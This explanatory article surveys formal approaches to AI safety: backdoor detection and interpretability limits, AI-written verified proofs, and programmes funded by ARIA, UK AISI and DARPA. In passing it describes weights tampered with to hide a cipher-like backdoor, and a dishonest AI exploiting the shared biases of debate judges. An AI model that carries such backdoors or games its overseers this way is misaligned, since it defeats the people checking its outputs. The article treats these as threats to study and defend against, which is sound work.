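Cryptography provides the most extreme examples of networks that nobody can analyse. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that even a network the size of GPT-3 could in principle hide a deception that no AI small enough to fit in our universe could find. But it argues that trained networks are a special class, because algorithms that can be learned are unlikely to be as scrambled as a cipher. Similarly, formal verification works on important programs that people have written, even though it cannot work on arbitrary programs.

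The backdoor theorem of Christiano and colleagues gives this reply some formal support, since it provides an efficient defence for efficiently learnable classes of functions. But it covers only random triggers, and nobody has proved that trained language models belong to such a class. UK AISI lists a related open problem. Most encryption needs large circuits, so backdoors might be easier to detect in a model that consists of a small circuit that uses simpler learned functions.

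The reply has gaps. An attacker who tampers with the weights could insert a cipher that training would never have found. An AI agent can also run ordinary encryption software, so the system may contain cryptography even if the weights do not. The post's author calls the arguments plausible stories and considers none of them more than 50 per cent likely. They are enough to answer the claim that interpretability can't work, which was the post's aim, but not enough to rely on for safety.

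### What AI theorem provers change

AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, which greatly reduces the effort of finding them. A small program called a kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and expects AI to change that.

AI could also find kinds of proof that existing verifiers don't search for. Every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long, but a person can prove it in a few lines by induction. An AI that invents suitable lemmas might likewise prove that a network is safe without splitting the proof into 2ᵏ cases.

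But a safe network may have no short proof of safety for an AI to find. If NP and coNP differ, then in every formal system some safe networks have none. Gross and colleagues suspect that the errors in a trained network mostly cancel for no particular reason, in which case a proof has to go through them in detail. If the shortest proof has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an AI that writes a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to write it.

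A checked proof also doesn't show that the specification is right. For example, a kernel will accept a proof of "if x > 1 and x < 0, then f(x) ≤ 0.9" for the running example, and for any other network, because no number is both above 1 and below 0. A mistake like this could be hard to spot in a specification thousands of lines long, especially if an AI wrote the specification as well as the proof. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Part of ARIA's programme therefore pays for tools that help people audit them, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions.

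### Who is paying, and for what

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and originally directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results on systems such as power grids. Success was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification.

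The programme has since dropped its plan to train specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems. Ammann, who took over as director, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

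The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027. A funding call for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them, closed on 1 July 2026. The precedent is a DARPA programme, HACMS, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One early Safeguarded AI team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This work is useful groundwork but does not provide a new guarantee about neural networks.

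UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications and made 60 awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By the time the UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

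Complexity theory is only one of the fund's areas. UK AISI illustrates the range with three projects, which concern an AI system designed to be safe, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training. It wants theorists to produce better debate protocols, defences against backdoors, a proof of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, and ways to estimate the probability of rare failures. It would welcome even an estimation algorithm too slow to use. UK AISI at first promised another round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

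The American agency DARPA funds a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ). DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compared the mathematics the agency wanted for AI with that behind bridges, jets and rockets. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), treats the possibility of guarantees as a hypothesis to test. Some teams develop theories that predict how a model will perform on new problems, and others check the predictions. For individual problems, predictions must be within 5 per cent of the measured result, so if a model gets 80 per cent of new questions right, the prediction must be between 76 and 84 per cent.

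This guarantee would help people decide when to rely on a model, but it covers only typical performance. A prediction can be accurate to within 5 per cent and still miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a million runs.

DARPA awarded AIQ contracts in May 2025, including one worth about $1.8 million to SRI International, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test the theories on full-scale models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports its early output as a workshop paper on how to document AI evaluations. The programme has two 18-month phases, so if work began when DARPA awarded the contracts, the first phase ended around November 2026.

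### Is there a threshold theorem for AI safety?

No theorem has yet given these programmes what the quantum threshold theorem gave ARDA's roadmap: an error rate for laboratories to reach and a proof of what they would gain by reaching it. DARPA's 5 per cent is easy to measure, but no theorem connects it to safe operation. ARIA's change of course was a response to faster AI progress, and its main precedent is a successful demonstration.

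The debate theorem comes closest to covering the properties AI safety needs, since UK AISI has built many of its open problems around it. But nobody has an established way to measure whether a real argument is stable enough for the theorem to apply. UK AISI has asked researchers for a threshold theorem that would show how to make fragile arguments in ordinary language reliable, as error correction does for computation.

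If a judge assesses each step of a 100-step argument correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting every step right is only 37 per cent. With three judges who make independent errors and vote on each step, it rises to 97 per cent. But if all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 37 per cent. The quantum theorem also needs errors to be nearly independent, and physicists can design hardware with that in mind. Human judges share many biases, which a dishonest AI would have reason to look for.
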